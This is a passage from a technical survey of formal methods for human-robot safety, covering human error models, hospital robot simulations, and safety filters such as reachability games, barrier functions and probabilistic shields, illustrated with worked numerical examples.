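where F≤τ means "at some moment within the next τ seconds". The result is an estimate with a confidence interval, so it does not prove that anything is impossible. It also suits common events better than rare ones. An interval of plus or minus five percentage points cannot distinguish a 0.02% chance of exposure from zero. To be 95% confident that the chance per cycle is below 0.02%, the engineer would need about 15,000 simulated cycles without a single exposure.

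### Ways of modelling the worker

The calculation above models the worker's behaviour as a random choice between two outcomes with fixed probabilities. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) surveys more detailed models.

Task models divide a job into smaller and smaller actions, so that "load the part" becomes picking it up, placing it and stepping back. The breakdown makes clear what the person is supposed to do and when the robot depends on those actions. But most task models describe only correct performance, and Askarpour finds that they are hard to reuse for a different job.

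Cognitive models simulate the memory and reasoning behind an act, so they could represent a worker who trusts the scanner so much that he no longer steps back. Two of the best known, SOAR and ACT-R, lack the formal definition that a model checker needs, and translating them is slow, specialised work. SOAR also allows only one operation at a time, so it cannot represent someone who signals to the robot while walking towards it. Programmable User Models are easier to formalise. They separate the machine's actual state from what the user believes it to be, so they can represent a worker who thinks the arm has shut down when it is only waiting for a part. However, they are large, and every simplified version has been specific to its application.

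Many models also depend on states of mind that nobody can observe directly. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, list several, including workload, trust and boredom, and consider them useful to engineers though hard to define or measure. They also point out that safety analyses have traditionally treated the human operator only as a safeguard against hazards, although operators fail too.

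A catalogue of errors lists the mistakes an observer would see, without modelling the thinking behind them. *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2023) uses a catalogue by Erik Hollnagel with eight basic forms. A person may repeat an action, swap two actions, leave one out, act too late or too early, substitute an equivalent action, insert a harmless extra one, or do something that ruins the plan. For example, a person who presses the start button before stepping back has acted too early. Each form can become an extra transition in a state machine, which makes catalogues convenient for model checking. But because the catalogue ignores causes, it doesn't show which errors tend to occur together.

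A person's physical condition matters as well as their actions, particularly when the person is a patient. A hybrid automaton is a state machine with quantities that change continuously within each state, such as position, battery charge or tiredness. Lestingi and her co-authors, most of them at the Politecnico di Milano, have used hybrid automata to build a series of models of hospital robots.

### A hospital robot and its patients

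*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) simulates a robot leading a patient along a corridor. The robot starts and stops at random, and the patient tires while walking and recovers while standing. The estimated probability that the patient collapses from exhaustion while the robot is moving is negligible for the first five minutes and passes 90% after two hours. These figures do not describe any real hospital, because the corridor is endless and the tiring rate is assumed, but they do reveal a design fault, since the robot ignores how tired the patient is. The paper proposes that the robot monitor the patient's fatigue and stop when it gets too high.

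Later versions use a fuller fatigue model, in which F runs from 0 (rested) to 1 (exhausted) and F₀ is the fatigue left over from the previous period:

walking: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)·e^(−λt)
resting: F(t) = F₀·e^(−ρt)

With both rates at 0.005 per second, the value from the corridor study, a rested patient who walks for two minutes reaches a fatigue level of 0.45. A minute's rest lowers this to 0.33, and another two minutes of walking raises it to 0.63. The rates vary at random between people, with averages that depend on age and health. The model covers only muscular fatigue, and boredom may matter more for someone who loads 500 parts a day.

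Lestingi, Sbrolli and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modeling and Verification of Multi-Robot Interactive Scenarios in Service Settings*, extended the approach to several robots and people. *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's estimates with 337 real runs of a small wheeled robot in three simple scenarios. When the robot had to lead a person to a cupboard within 53 seconds, the model estimated an 85.9% probability of success, and the success rate in real runs of that task was 86.5%. With a limit of 40 seconds, the estimate was 43.3% and the real success rate was 50.0%, the largest gap in the comparison.

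The real robot was accompanied by a simulated human, controlled by code generated from the same automata that had produced the estimates. The close match is therefore good evidence about the robot's movement, battery and communications, but almost no evidence about people. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave validation with real people to future work. In *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021) had already called the human model an "underapproximation" of real behaviour, meaning that people do things the model does not include.

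Even so, the model can help a hospital choose between plans. In one mission, the robot takes a patient to a waiting room, helps a doctor collect equipment, and then returns to take the patient to the examination room. The estimated chance of finishing within 300 seconds was 42%. When the robot took the patient straight to the examination room, the estimated chance rose to between 90% and 100%, and the patient's peak fatigue fell from 0.27 to 0.10. The second plan works only if the examination room is free.

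### Adding mistakes

The study of human errors adds six of Hollnagel's eight forms of error to these models. For example, when the robot's controller tells a person to start walking, the person obeys with probability p. If the person doesn't obey, the controller repeats the instruction a moment later, so the chance that the person ignores k instructions in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. Simulated people may also set off without being told, take too long, return to normal speed while still too close to the robot, or suddenly fall ill.

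Lestingi and colleagues gave everyone ordinary error rates, then changed one person at a time and estimated the chance of completing the mission within its time limit. These are some of the results:

| Mission and time limit | Person changed | Ordinary error rates | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, 700 s | Patient prone to sudden illness | 80% | 25% |
| One patient, 700 s | Inattentive patient | 80% | 55% |
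| Two patients, 1,500 s | Elderly patient prone to sudden illness | 80% | Just over 10% |
| Two patients, 1,500 s | Busy doctor awaiting a delivery | 80% | 75% |
| Ward emergency, 600 s | Busy doctor working with the robot | 90% | 45–50% |
| Ward emergency, 600 s | Inexperienced doctor working with the robot | 90% | Below 27% |

All the figures are approximate. Lestingi and colleagues report the last two as drops of about 45% and more than 70%, and the values in the table are consistent with reading these drops as either percentage points or proportions.

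How much a doctor's inexperience matters depends on the task. It made no real difference in the one-patient mission, where the doctor walks ahead of the robot. A healthy person walks at about 1.4 metres per second and the robot moves at no more than 0.26, so the two are rarely close together. In the ward emergency, the doctor works right beside the robot, and inexperience did more damage than being busy. A hospital could train that doctor or assign someone else without changing the robot.

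These percentages, however, don't measure safety alone, because a mission that finishes late lowers the success rate just as a patient's collapse does. A hospital would want separate estimates for collisions and medical emergencies before using such a robot.

### Where the probabilities come from

Lestingi and colleagues had no suitable data, so they chose their error rates arbitrarily. They argue that this matters little because they wanted to show how errors affect the design process, not to predict real outcomes. That is reasonable when comparing the same error across two tasks, but less convincing when comparing different errors, because sudden illness may look worse than inattention only because its "critical" setting was more extreme.

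Methods for estimating human reliability, such as THERP and HEART, attach probabilities to errors, but Askarpour warns that their models depend strongly on the case study and need extensive customisation. Data on people's movements are also often too coarse. Phone and satellite positioning can show that a worker crossed the room, but not that she put her hand in the gripper. Askarpour would like manufacturers and users to pool their logs into shared datasets for each kind of work.

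A factory could count errors in its own cell, but this takes a long time. If an observer sees the worker stay inside ten times in 500 cycles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. With the scanner's 1% miss rate, the daily chance of an exposure is then between about 5% and 17%. The miss rate is harder to establish, because the factory would need about 300 stays without a miss to be 95% confident that it is below 1%. At ten stays a day, that takes thirty working days. Engineers could speed this up by having people stand in the danger area with the arm switched off. But the testers would probably stand where the scanner can see them, whereas a worker freeing a jammed part might be crouching behind the fixture.

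In that case the two errors are not independent, because the jam both keeps the worker inside and hides him from the scanner. If the scanner misses 10% of real stays instead of 1%, the daily chance of an exposure rises from 9.5% to about 63%. Multiplying two separately measured error rates gives the wrong answer, even if both measurements are accurate.

Cycles can depend on each other too. Suppose the scanner's misses all fall on one day in a hundred, when its lens is dirty and it detects nobody. Exposures still average one every ten days. The chance of any exposure on a given day falls to about 1%, but there are about ten on a day when the lens is dirty. The model of ignored instructions has a similar problem. If a patient obeys 80% of the time, the formula gives a 0.8% chance that he ignores three instructions in a row, but a patient who cannot hear the robot will ignore all three.

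Fatigue links cycles more gradually. If the worker's chance of staying inside rises steadily from 2% to 5% over the day, the chance of at least one exposure is about 16%. In the hospital models, fatigue makes sudden illness more likely but not ordinary mistakes. Lestingi and colleagues leave the link between fatigue and mistakes to later work.

Because these probabilities are so uncertain, changing the task so that the error cannot happen is often better. If the factory moves the start button well out of reach of the fixture, the worker can no longer press it while leaning in. If the engineer then reruns the model checker, it may find a new counterexample in which a colleague presses the button for the worker. For errors that redesign cannot remove, engineers can use the same state machines to compute a shield, which blocks unsafe actions while the arm is running.

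## Building the filter that overrides unsafe actions

The corridor robot's planner proposes that the robot drive on at 1 metre per second while somebody walks towards it. The safety filter has to pass or replace proposals like this several times a second. Hsu and colleagues divide every such filter into a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback such as braking or backing away, and a rule for intervening. The monitor may pass an action only if the fallback would still keep everyone safe afterwards, so the robot always has a safe fallback available.

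The hard part of building the filter is the test for whether an action is safe. Engineers can build this test by solving a game with the person as the opponent, limiting how quickly the safety margin may shrink, or computing a table of permitted actions from a discrete model. All three methods depend on what the designer assumes the person may do, but each uses that assumption in a different part of the mathematics.

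### Solving a game against the person

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability begins with the failure set, F. For the corridor robot, the state x is the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, and F could contain every state in which they are within 1 metre of each other. The designer describes F with a safety margin g(x) that is negative inside F and positive outside it, which could be the distance between the robot and the person minus 1 metre.

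The rest is a pursuit game. Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, showed that one can replace the question of whether the pursuer catches the evader with the question of how close the pursuer gets. The robot tries to make the smallest margin during the encounter as large as possible, and the person tries to make it as small as possible. If u is the robot's action, d is the person's, and f(x, u, d) is the state one step later, the Isaacs equation gives the outcome when both play as well as they can:

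Vₖ(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, d)) }.

The computer starts at a final step H, where V equals g(x), and works backwards. The outer minimum keeps track of the worst margin along the way. Inside it, the robot acts first and the person responds, so the result holds even if the person can react to the robot instantly.

A one-dimensional version can be solved by hand. Suppose the corridor is endless and too narrow for passing, the robot can drive or reverse at up to 1 m/s, and the person can walk at up to 1.5 m/s. In the worst case, the person keeps walking towards the robot at full speed. The robot's best response is to back away at full speed, but the gap still shrinks by half a metre every second. Starting from a distance of D metres, the margin above the 1-metre minimum after n seconds is D − 1 − n/2. From 3 metres, the robot can keep its distance for four seconds,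 and no starting distance is safe forever. If the person walks at no more than 0.5 m/s, the robot can back away faster than they approach, so every distance of at least 1 metre is safe. Lowering the person's assumed top speed from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s therefore changes the safe set from empty to almost the whole corridor.

A designer could avoid the empty set by changing what counts as failure. For passive safety, which forbids collisions only while the robot is moving, solving the game gives Mitsch and colleagues' clearance formula without its reaction-time terms. Most problems have no such formula, so a computer solves the equation on a grid.

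Once V stops changing from one step to the next, the safe set is the set of states where V is at least zero. The monitor passes an action if V would still be at least zero after the person's worst-case response. Otherwise, the robot takes the fallback action, which is the one that maximises V. No filter can interfere less and still be safe, because this one blocks only actions that could take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. But if the planner keeps commanding forward motion at the boundary of that set, the robot switches back and forth between the planner's action and the fallback, and its motion becomes jerky.

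The computation needed for the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit at six continuous variables. The robot's position, heading and speed use four, and one pedestrian's position uses the other two. With 30 grid points per variable, the grid has 729 million points. A second pedestrian would multiply this by 900, to about 656 billion.

The person enters the equation only through the set of actions d over which it minimises. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) simulates a car that meets someone crossing the road and cannot tell at first whether they are on foot or on a Segway. Along one axis, a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s. An ordinary filter has to guard against both possibilities for the whole encounter, but Hu's filter stops guarding against one when the car's belief in it falls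 low enough.

### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

With a control barrier function, the designer doesn't solve the game, but proposes a margin function h(x) that is at least zero throughout the intended safe set. The filter then requires at every moment that

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h,

where γ is a positive constant. (The general version allows any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.) The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly once it is small, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If it starts out positive, it never becomes negative.

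For the corridor robot, let h be the distance to the person minus 1 metre, and let γ be 1 per second. If the robot approaches at speed u and the person at speed p, the margin shrinks at u + p, so the condition becomes u ≤ h − p. The robot has no control over p, so the filter uses the largest value that the human model allows. This gives the following speed limits, where a negative value means that the robot has to back away:

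| Distance | Margin h | Limit if the person may approach at 1.5 m/s | Limit if the person may approach at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | 1.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | −0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.0 m/s | 0 m/s |

When the person is 3 metres away, a filter that allows for them approaching at 1.5 m/s halves the robot's planned speed of 1 m/s, while one that allows for only 0.5 m/s leaves it unchanged. At 2 metres, the first filter makes the robot retreat even if the person is standing still. The robot would settle 2.5 metres from this person and come no closer.

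The less cautious filter is worse if its assumption is wrong. If it allows for a walking speed of 0.5 m/s but the person keeps walking at 1.5 m/s, a person who starts 3 metres away breaches the 1-metre margin after about 1.1 seconds. The person reaches the robot after about 2.8 seconds, even though it is by then reversing at its top speed of 1 m/s.

When the robot can move in more than one direction, many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the planner's proposal by minimising

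½·‖u − u_task‖², subject to the barrier condition,

where u_task is the proposed action. If the robot's equations of motion are linear in its action, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. Suppose the robot can move sideways, the person is 2 metres away at 60 degrees to the left of its path, and the filter allows for 1.5 m/s. The filter changes a proposed 1 m/s forwards into 0.5 m/s forwards and 0.87 m/s to the right. If the person is straight ahead, it only makes the robot back away, because at that instant a sidestep would not change the distance between them. The planner has to come up with the detour itself.

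Solving the quadratic program is easy once someone has a valid barrier function, but Hsu and colleagues call finding one an open research challenge. The robot must be able to satisfy the condition everywhere in the safe set, and "distance minus 1 metre" fails this test in two ways. First, at 1 metre, an assumed approach speed of 1.5 m/s requires the robot to reverse at 1.5 m/s, which it cannot do. This is the same problem as the empty safe set in the game. Second, the robot needs time to brake. Its speed limit drops to the planned 1 m/s at a distance of 3.5 metres and, with the person approaching at 1.5 m/s, is then falling at 2.5 m/s², faster than a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can slow down. The designer needs a margin that already subtracts the distance covered during braking.

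The two constructions can be combined. When the solution V of the Isaacs equation is smooth enough, it is a valid barrier function. A filter built from V has the largest possible safe set and intervenes more smoothly, but the limit on the number of variables still applies because V must be computed first.

### Learning how drivers divide the effort of avoidance

The cautious corridor filter makes the robot do all the work of avoiding the person. Drivers usually divide the work between them, and Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, build this into the barrier condition. In the corridor, their method would replace the single condition u + p ≤ h with one for each party:

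robot: u ≤ h/2 − s
person: p ≤ h/2 + s

Here s is the extra share of the effort the robot takes on, which is negative if the robot does less than half. Adding the two lines gives the original condition, so the margin stays positive as long as both parties do their share. At 3 metres, an even split allows each 1 m/s. Setting s to 0.5 m/s limits the robot to 0.5 m/s, as in the cautious filter, and allows the person 1.5 m/s.

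Cosner and colleagues learned the shares for cars from traffic recorded in Boston's Seaport district, part of the public nuScenes dataset. Their neural network takes an image of the scene and the relative motion of two vehicles, and outputs a share for each. It is trained to find shares that the recorded drivers kept to. Many shares fit, because it's unclear from a recording whether a driver slowed down out of necessity or by preference, so the training favours the largest shares that the drivers' behaviour still satisfies. The results are plausible. The car behind has more responsibility than the one in front, and a car waiting at an intersection has to keep out of the way of one already crossing.

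They tested the filter on a simulated driver, made reckless by adding 1 m/s² to every acceleration, in 120 ten-second traffic scenes. They compared the learned shares with an even split and with a worst-case filter that accounts for any action by the other drivers.

| Measure | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violations in recorded human driving | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
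| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance-covered score | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

The safety violations correspond to one, three and one of the 120 scenes, so the test is too small to rank the filters on safety. The evidence on performance is stronger. With the learned shares, the car covered about 6% more distance than with the worst-case filter and spent about a third as much time off the road. Even the worst-case filter had a violation, possibly because all three filters could relax the constraint when no action satisfied it.

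The proof requires every driver to do their share, but the recorded drivers broke the learned constraint in almost a tenth of the validation data. Most of these cases were probably harmless, since the constraint limits how fast a margin shrinks and a driver can break it with plenty of room left, but the guarantee does not cover them. The model also leaves out pedestrians, so a designer could not simply apply the learned shares in a hospital corridor.

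### Computing a table of permitted actions

A shield uses a model with discrete states and actions, like the state machines for the machining cell. Suppose the arm can be parked, halfway out or in the fixture, and needs one step to move between neighbouring positions. The worker can be inside the danger area or one, two or three steps away from it. Two of the twelve possible states are harmful because the worker is inside the danger area while the arm is halfway out or in the fixture.

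The computer first removes the harmful states. It then removes every state in which, whatever the arm does, some move by the worker leads to a state already removed. For example, it removes the state with the arm in the fixture and the worker one step away, because the arm can get only halfway back before the worker is inside. The computer repeats this step until there are no more states to remove, which here leaves nine. In each of these, the shield permits the actions that lead to one of the nine whatever the worker does. The arm may enter the fixture when the worker is three steps away, but not two. This is the same game as in the Isaacs equation, but with only two outcomes, safe and unsafe.

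The machine's usefulness again depends on the human model. If the model assumes the worker may run and cover two steps at a time, the same calculation always keeps the arm out of the fixture.

A scanner that misses people causes a more basic problem. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that a classical shield blocks every action that could later lead to harm, however small the probability. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the kind of model used earlier for the worker and the scanner.) If the scanner can always miss someone, the shield never lets the arm move. The engineer instead wants a shield that keeps the total probability of harm below a limit.

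A δ-shield blocks an action when it raises the risk too far above that of the safest alternative. Heck and colleagues show that this does not guarantee a limit on overall risk, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. In one of their examples, the safest behaviour has a 10% chance of harm. Taking a risky action at one of two points raises this to 19%, and taking it at both raises it to 27.1%. If the limit is 20%, the machine may take only one of the risks, but a δ-shield that tolerates a doubling of the risk at each step permits both.

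Remembering past risks helps but does not fully solve the problem. Suppose chance sends a robot into one of two rooms with equal probability, each room contains an action that is certain to cause harm, and the limit is 50%. A robot that would take the harmful action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would take it in both is not. When the robot proposes the harmful action in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. A shield that permits the action in both rooms is unsafe, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with a robot that would have taken it only there and was therefore within the limit. Heck and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models for which no shield is both safe and free of unnecessary interference.

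Their best compromise is a "saturated" shield, which stays within the limit but could not permit anything more without exceeding it. In the example, such a shield might permit the harmful action in the first room and always block it in the second. They work towards a saturated shield using logs of the machine's behaviour. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions, and a logged choice is added if even the riskiest behaviour then permitted would stay within the limit. The shield can also learn while the machine is in use, but it can permit new choices only after each run ends. If it updated during a run, it would permit the harmful action in whichever room the robot entered.

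In one simulated test, a delivery drone had a 24% chance of crashing without a shield, above the limit of 20%. The classical shield permitted about 21% of the drone's choices. A variant of the δ-shield permitted all of them and left the risk at 24%. The shield built from logs permitted about 66% of the choices at a risk of 20%, and the version that learned during use permitted about 54% at a risk of 16%. The new shields sometimes permitted hardly more choices than the classical one. Even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries a second, so computing time was not a problem.

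### When the probabilities are uncertain

Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows every probability exactly, which is rarely true for a model that includes people. In the machining cell, even after 500 observed cycles, the worker's true error rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 3.6%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute shields directly from such intervals. At each step, they assume that every probability takes the most harmful value in its interval. With a scanner that misses 1% of stays, the calculated chance of an exposure per cycle is 0.036%, compared with 0.02% using the observed rate of 2%. If the limit were 0.03%, a shield based on the observed rate would let the arm start, and a robust shield would not.

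Their shield also keeps a budget for the remaining risk. Before each action, the software that controls the machine must divide this budget among the states that might come next, so that the expected total does not exceed what is left, even under the most harmful probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits only safe behaviour and, under some conditions, can permit every safe behaviour. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the budget supplies the missing information. In the example with two rooms, the robot would have to commit its budget to one room or the other before chance decided where it went.

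Tests of the method used simulated tasks, including versions of Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on single estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it but performed poorly with little data, and in one task there was too little data to build one. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the assurance about rare failures comes from the proof rather than the tests.

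Applying this to people is difficult. A simulator can repeat an action 20,000 times, but nobody can observe 20,000 workers in every situation of interest. Intervals based on samples also can't show that an act never happens. If nobody has climbed over the fixture in 500 cycles, the designer has to assume either that it can't happen or that every possible act has at least some minimum probability.

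Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, handle uncertainty by leaving it in the proof as a symbol. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. The train has speed v, maximum acceleration A and braking rate B, and its controller acts at least once every T seconds. The shield lets it accelerate only if the distance to the stopping point is at least

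v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B).

If the train's exact braking rate is unknown, the proof uses a lower bound, which the controller raises as it measures how the train responds. At 20 m/s, a guaranteed braking rate of 0.6 m/s² means a braking distance of 333 metres. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.85 m/s², the distance falls to 235 metres without anyone having to redo the proof. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds only make the shield more permissive, so that new information never causes a state already classified as safe to be reclassified as unsafe. The measurements are noisy, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

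Such a proof could treat a person's top speed as the unknown quantity, but the designer would also have to assume something about how people change their behaviour. The method works for the train because its brakes respond in much the same way from one measurement to the next. Someone who has walked slowly for ten seconds may still start running, so observations of a person do not by themselves bound their future speed.

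### Delay, approximation and scale

All these proofs describe a simplified machine, and the simplifications matter in different ways. This table compares the constructions, including neural approximations of the game:

| Construction | Human model | Scale | What the proof gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game solved on a grid | Set of possible actions | Up to six continuous variables | Safety against every action in the set, apart from numerical error |
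| Barrier function | Highest approach speed, or a share of the effort | Larger systems, if somebody finds a valid function | Safety while the person stays within the limit or does their share |
| Discrete shield | List of possible moves, or their probabilities | 87,000 states in the largest test by Heck and colleagues | Certain safety, or a limit on the probability of harm |
| Neural approximation of the game | Actions simulated in training | 18 variables in Hu's simulation | Nothing without further checks |

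Real filters act at intervals, not continuously as the barrier condition assumes. Hsu and colleagues show that γ must be less than 1/Δt, where Δt is the time between control steps. With γ at 1 per second and ten steps a second, the robot can use up at most a tenth of its margin in one step. If a designer raised γ to 10 per second to make the robot less conservative, it could use up the whole margin in one step. The calculation also treats the margin's rate of change as constant during each step, so practical filters usually enforce a slightly stricter condition.

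Discrete models can also miss collisions that happen between time steps. With one-second steps, a robot and a person closing at 2.5 m/s could pass through each other undetected. The train shield of Feng and colleagues avoids this by including the delay T between control actions in the proof. At 20 m/s, with acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and braking of 1 m/s², the train needs about 203 metres of track ahead before it may accelerate if the controller acts every tenth of a second, and about 230 metres if it acts once a second.

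For systems too large for a grid, researchers train neural networks to approximate V from simulated encounters. A grid with 30 points for each of Hu's 18 variables, for example, would have more than 10²⁶ points. But a trained network does not guarantee safety, because it may overestimate V in states that training rarely reached, and the filter would then allow actions that it should block.

A sampling test can limit how often this happens. Hu builds on a test by Lin and Bansal, who use conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating models, to check neural filters. The engineer draws N random starting states from the learned safe set, simulates each one, and counts the failures, k. If

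Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k,

then, with confidence 1 − β, the chance of failure from a random starting state is at most ε. Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N runs. With no failures at all, 459 runs are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

This claim is much weaker than the one from the Isaacs equation. It is about an average over starting states, so the failures could all occur in one kind of situation, such as when a person steps out of a doorway. It also depends on how the simulated people behave.

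Hsu and colleagues describe a way to use neural networks without relying on them for the safety guarantee. The network supplies only the fallback, and before each action the filter checks this fallback by computing every state that could follow. If the network has learned a poor fallback, the filter intervenes more often than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. Inala and colleagues check gradual braking, a simpler fallback, in the same way, and Pek and Althoff also use this kind of check with simpler fallbacks. The check makes the filter somewhat more cautious than it needs to be, because the computed region tends to be larger than what could really happen, and the region grows with every action that the human model includes.

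## Narrowing the assumptions while watching the person

The more cautious barrier filter keeps the corridor robot 2.5 metres away even from someone who is standing still. That distance seems excessive if the person has spent the last minute reading a notice, but they may start walking towards the robot in the next second. A robot that narrows its assumptions as it watches someone must also be able to widen them quickly, and its designer has to work out what happens if it widens them too late.

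### People who mostly head for their goals

Many of these methods use the noisily rational model, in which people usually take the action that best serves their purpose but sometimes take a worse one. In situation x, the probability of action u is

P(u | x; β) = e^(β·Q(x, u)) / Σ e^(β·Q(x, u′)),

where Q scores how well an action serves the person's goal and the sum runs over all available actions u′. The coefficient β (beta) controls how strongly the person favours the better actions. At zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best one.

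Suppose somebody in the corridor is heading for a door 10 metres ahead, and each step takes them one metre forwards, backwards, left or right. Let Q for a step be minus the total distance they would walk to the door, including that step. Q is −10 for a step forwards, about −11.05 for a sidestep and −12 for a step back. With β at 3.3, the probabilities are 94% for a step forwards, 3% for a step left, 3% for a step right and 0.1% for a step back. With β at zero, all four steps have a probability of 25%.

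Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) interprets it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. If someone walks around spilt coffee that the robot has not detected, the detour looks improbable under that model. β is then low because the model omits the spill, even though the person is behaving sensibly.

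The robot keeps a belief b over several values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action it observes:

b′(β) = P(u | x; β)·b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′)·b(β′),

where the sum runs over all the values β′ under consideration. Fisac and colleagues use about ten values, but two are enough to show what happens. Call β = 3.3 the confident model and β = 0 the uniform model, and start with a belief of 50% in each. If the person sidesteps to the left, belief in the confident model falls to

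0.03 × 0.5 / (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 11%.

After a second sidestep, the robot's belief in the confident model is 1.4%. The robot predicts the next step by averaging the two models, weighted by its belief in each, so the predicted chance of another step to the left rises from 14% at the start to almost 25%. Belief in the confident model recovers more slowly than it fell, and the person has to take four steps straight ahead before it is above one half again.

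Bayes' rule alone would also make the robot too slow to change its beliefs. After ten straight steps from equal beliefs, the odds on the confident model are over 500,000 to one, and the person would have to sidestep seven times in a row to bring belief in that model below one half. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the robot's beliefs drift slowly back towards an even spread between observations, so that older observations count for less. If they drift 5% of the way back after each step, belief in the confident model levels off near 97%, and two sidesteps bring it down to 28%.

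### A quadcopter and a walking person

Fisac and colleagues used these predictions to plan flights for a small quadcopter in a room with one person. In the plans, the quadcopter moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction, about a quarter of the person's walking speed, so it can't rely on dodging at the last moment. To make the flights safe, they calculate how far the quadcopter could stray from its planned path under the worst disturbance and keep that whole region clear. For the person, they use the predicted probabilities instead of a worst case, and the planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision is above 1%.

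Calculating the risk of a whole path takes too long in flight, so the planner applies the 1% limit to the highest risk at any single point instead. For a path with twenty points at 1% each, the total risk could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how closely the risks are linked. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on the quadcopter replanning before the danger arrives. That is reasonable in practice, but it does not prove that the path's total risk stays below 1%.

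To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, comparing the adaptive version with one fixed at high confidence and one fixed at low confidence. When people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version generally kept further away from them and arrived sooner than the other two. When people headed for a place not on the robot's list of goals, the distances were similar and the adaptive version was several seconds faster. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person as a demonstration.

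The model assumes that the person does not react to the robot. This is automatically true of a replayed recording. It may be roughly true for a light drone overhead, and Fisac and colleagues point out that a person who moves out of the way only makes a collision less likely. People in the corridor do react, though. Someone who steps aside for the robot has taken an action that the model gave a 3% probability, so the robot loses confidence in its model just when the person is cooperating.

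### Sorting actions into likely and unlikely

A planner with a 1% limit needs accurate probabilities, and models of people rarely provide them. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) use the robot's belief about the person only to rule out actions whose probability is below a threshold. The robot treats all the other actions as equally possible and computes everywhere the person could go by taking them. The computation also accounts for how each action would change the belief, and therefore which actions are allowed next.

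In their example, a robot expects a person to walk to one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them to a third. An ordinary Bayesian predictor gives this path too little probability, and the robot collides with the person. With the two groups, walking straight ahead counts as likely under the same faulty model, so the robot leaves room for it. The prediction only has to put the person's real options in the right group. They also demonstrated the method on a small wheeled robot with a real participant.

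The threshold still matters. In the corridor example, if the robot starts with equal belief in each model and the threshold is 5%, it stops guarding against a sidestep after the person takes two straight steps. With a threshold of 2%, it never stops, because even the confident model gives each sidestep a 3% probability. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either threshold, but the robot is far bolder at 5%.

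The same framework can be used to calculate how long a robot must watch a person before it can act less cautiously. Bansal and colleagues consider a robot that initially assigns a 90% probability to a person wandering at random, when the person is in fact walking straight. Depending on how informative the person's steps are, the robot takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign a 90% probability to the person walking straight. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a person walking at 1.5, the gap between them shrinks by 8 metres in the shorter time and 28 in the longer, so in many corridors they would meet before the robot had enough evidence to reduce its caution.

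A confidence estimate can also adjust the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) use a predictor that gives an average and a spread for another driver's steering and acceleration. They divide the variance by β, which is 1 at full confidence, so a β of 0.25 doubles the spread. In one of their simulations, a driver makes a U-turn that the predictor did not expect, and the cars crash if the spread is not widened. Widening it lets the automated car detect the possible collision two seconds earlier and stop before the stop line. However, a second neural network computes the region the driver could reach, so the method needs further checks before it can support a guarantee.

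### Drivers who make room

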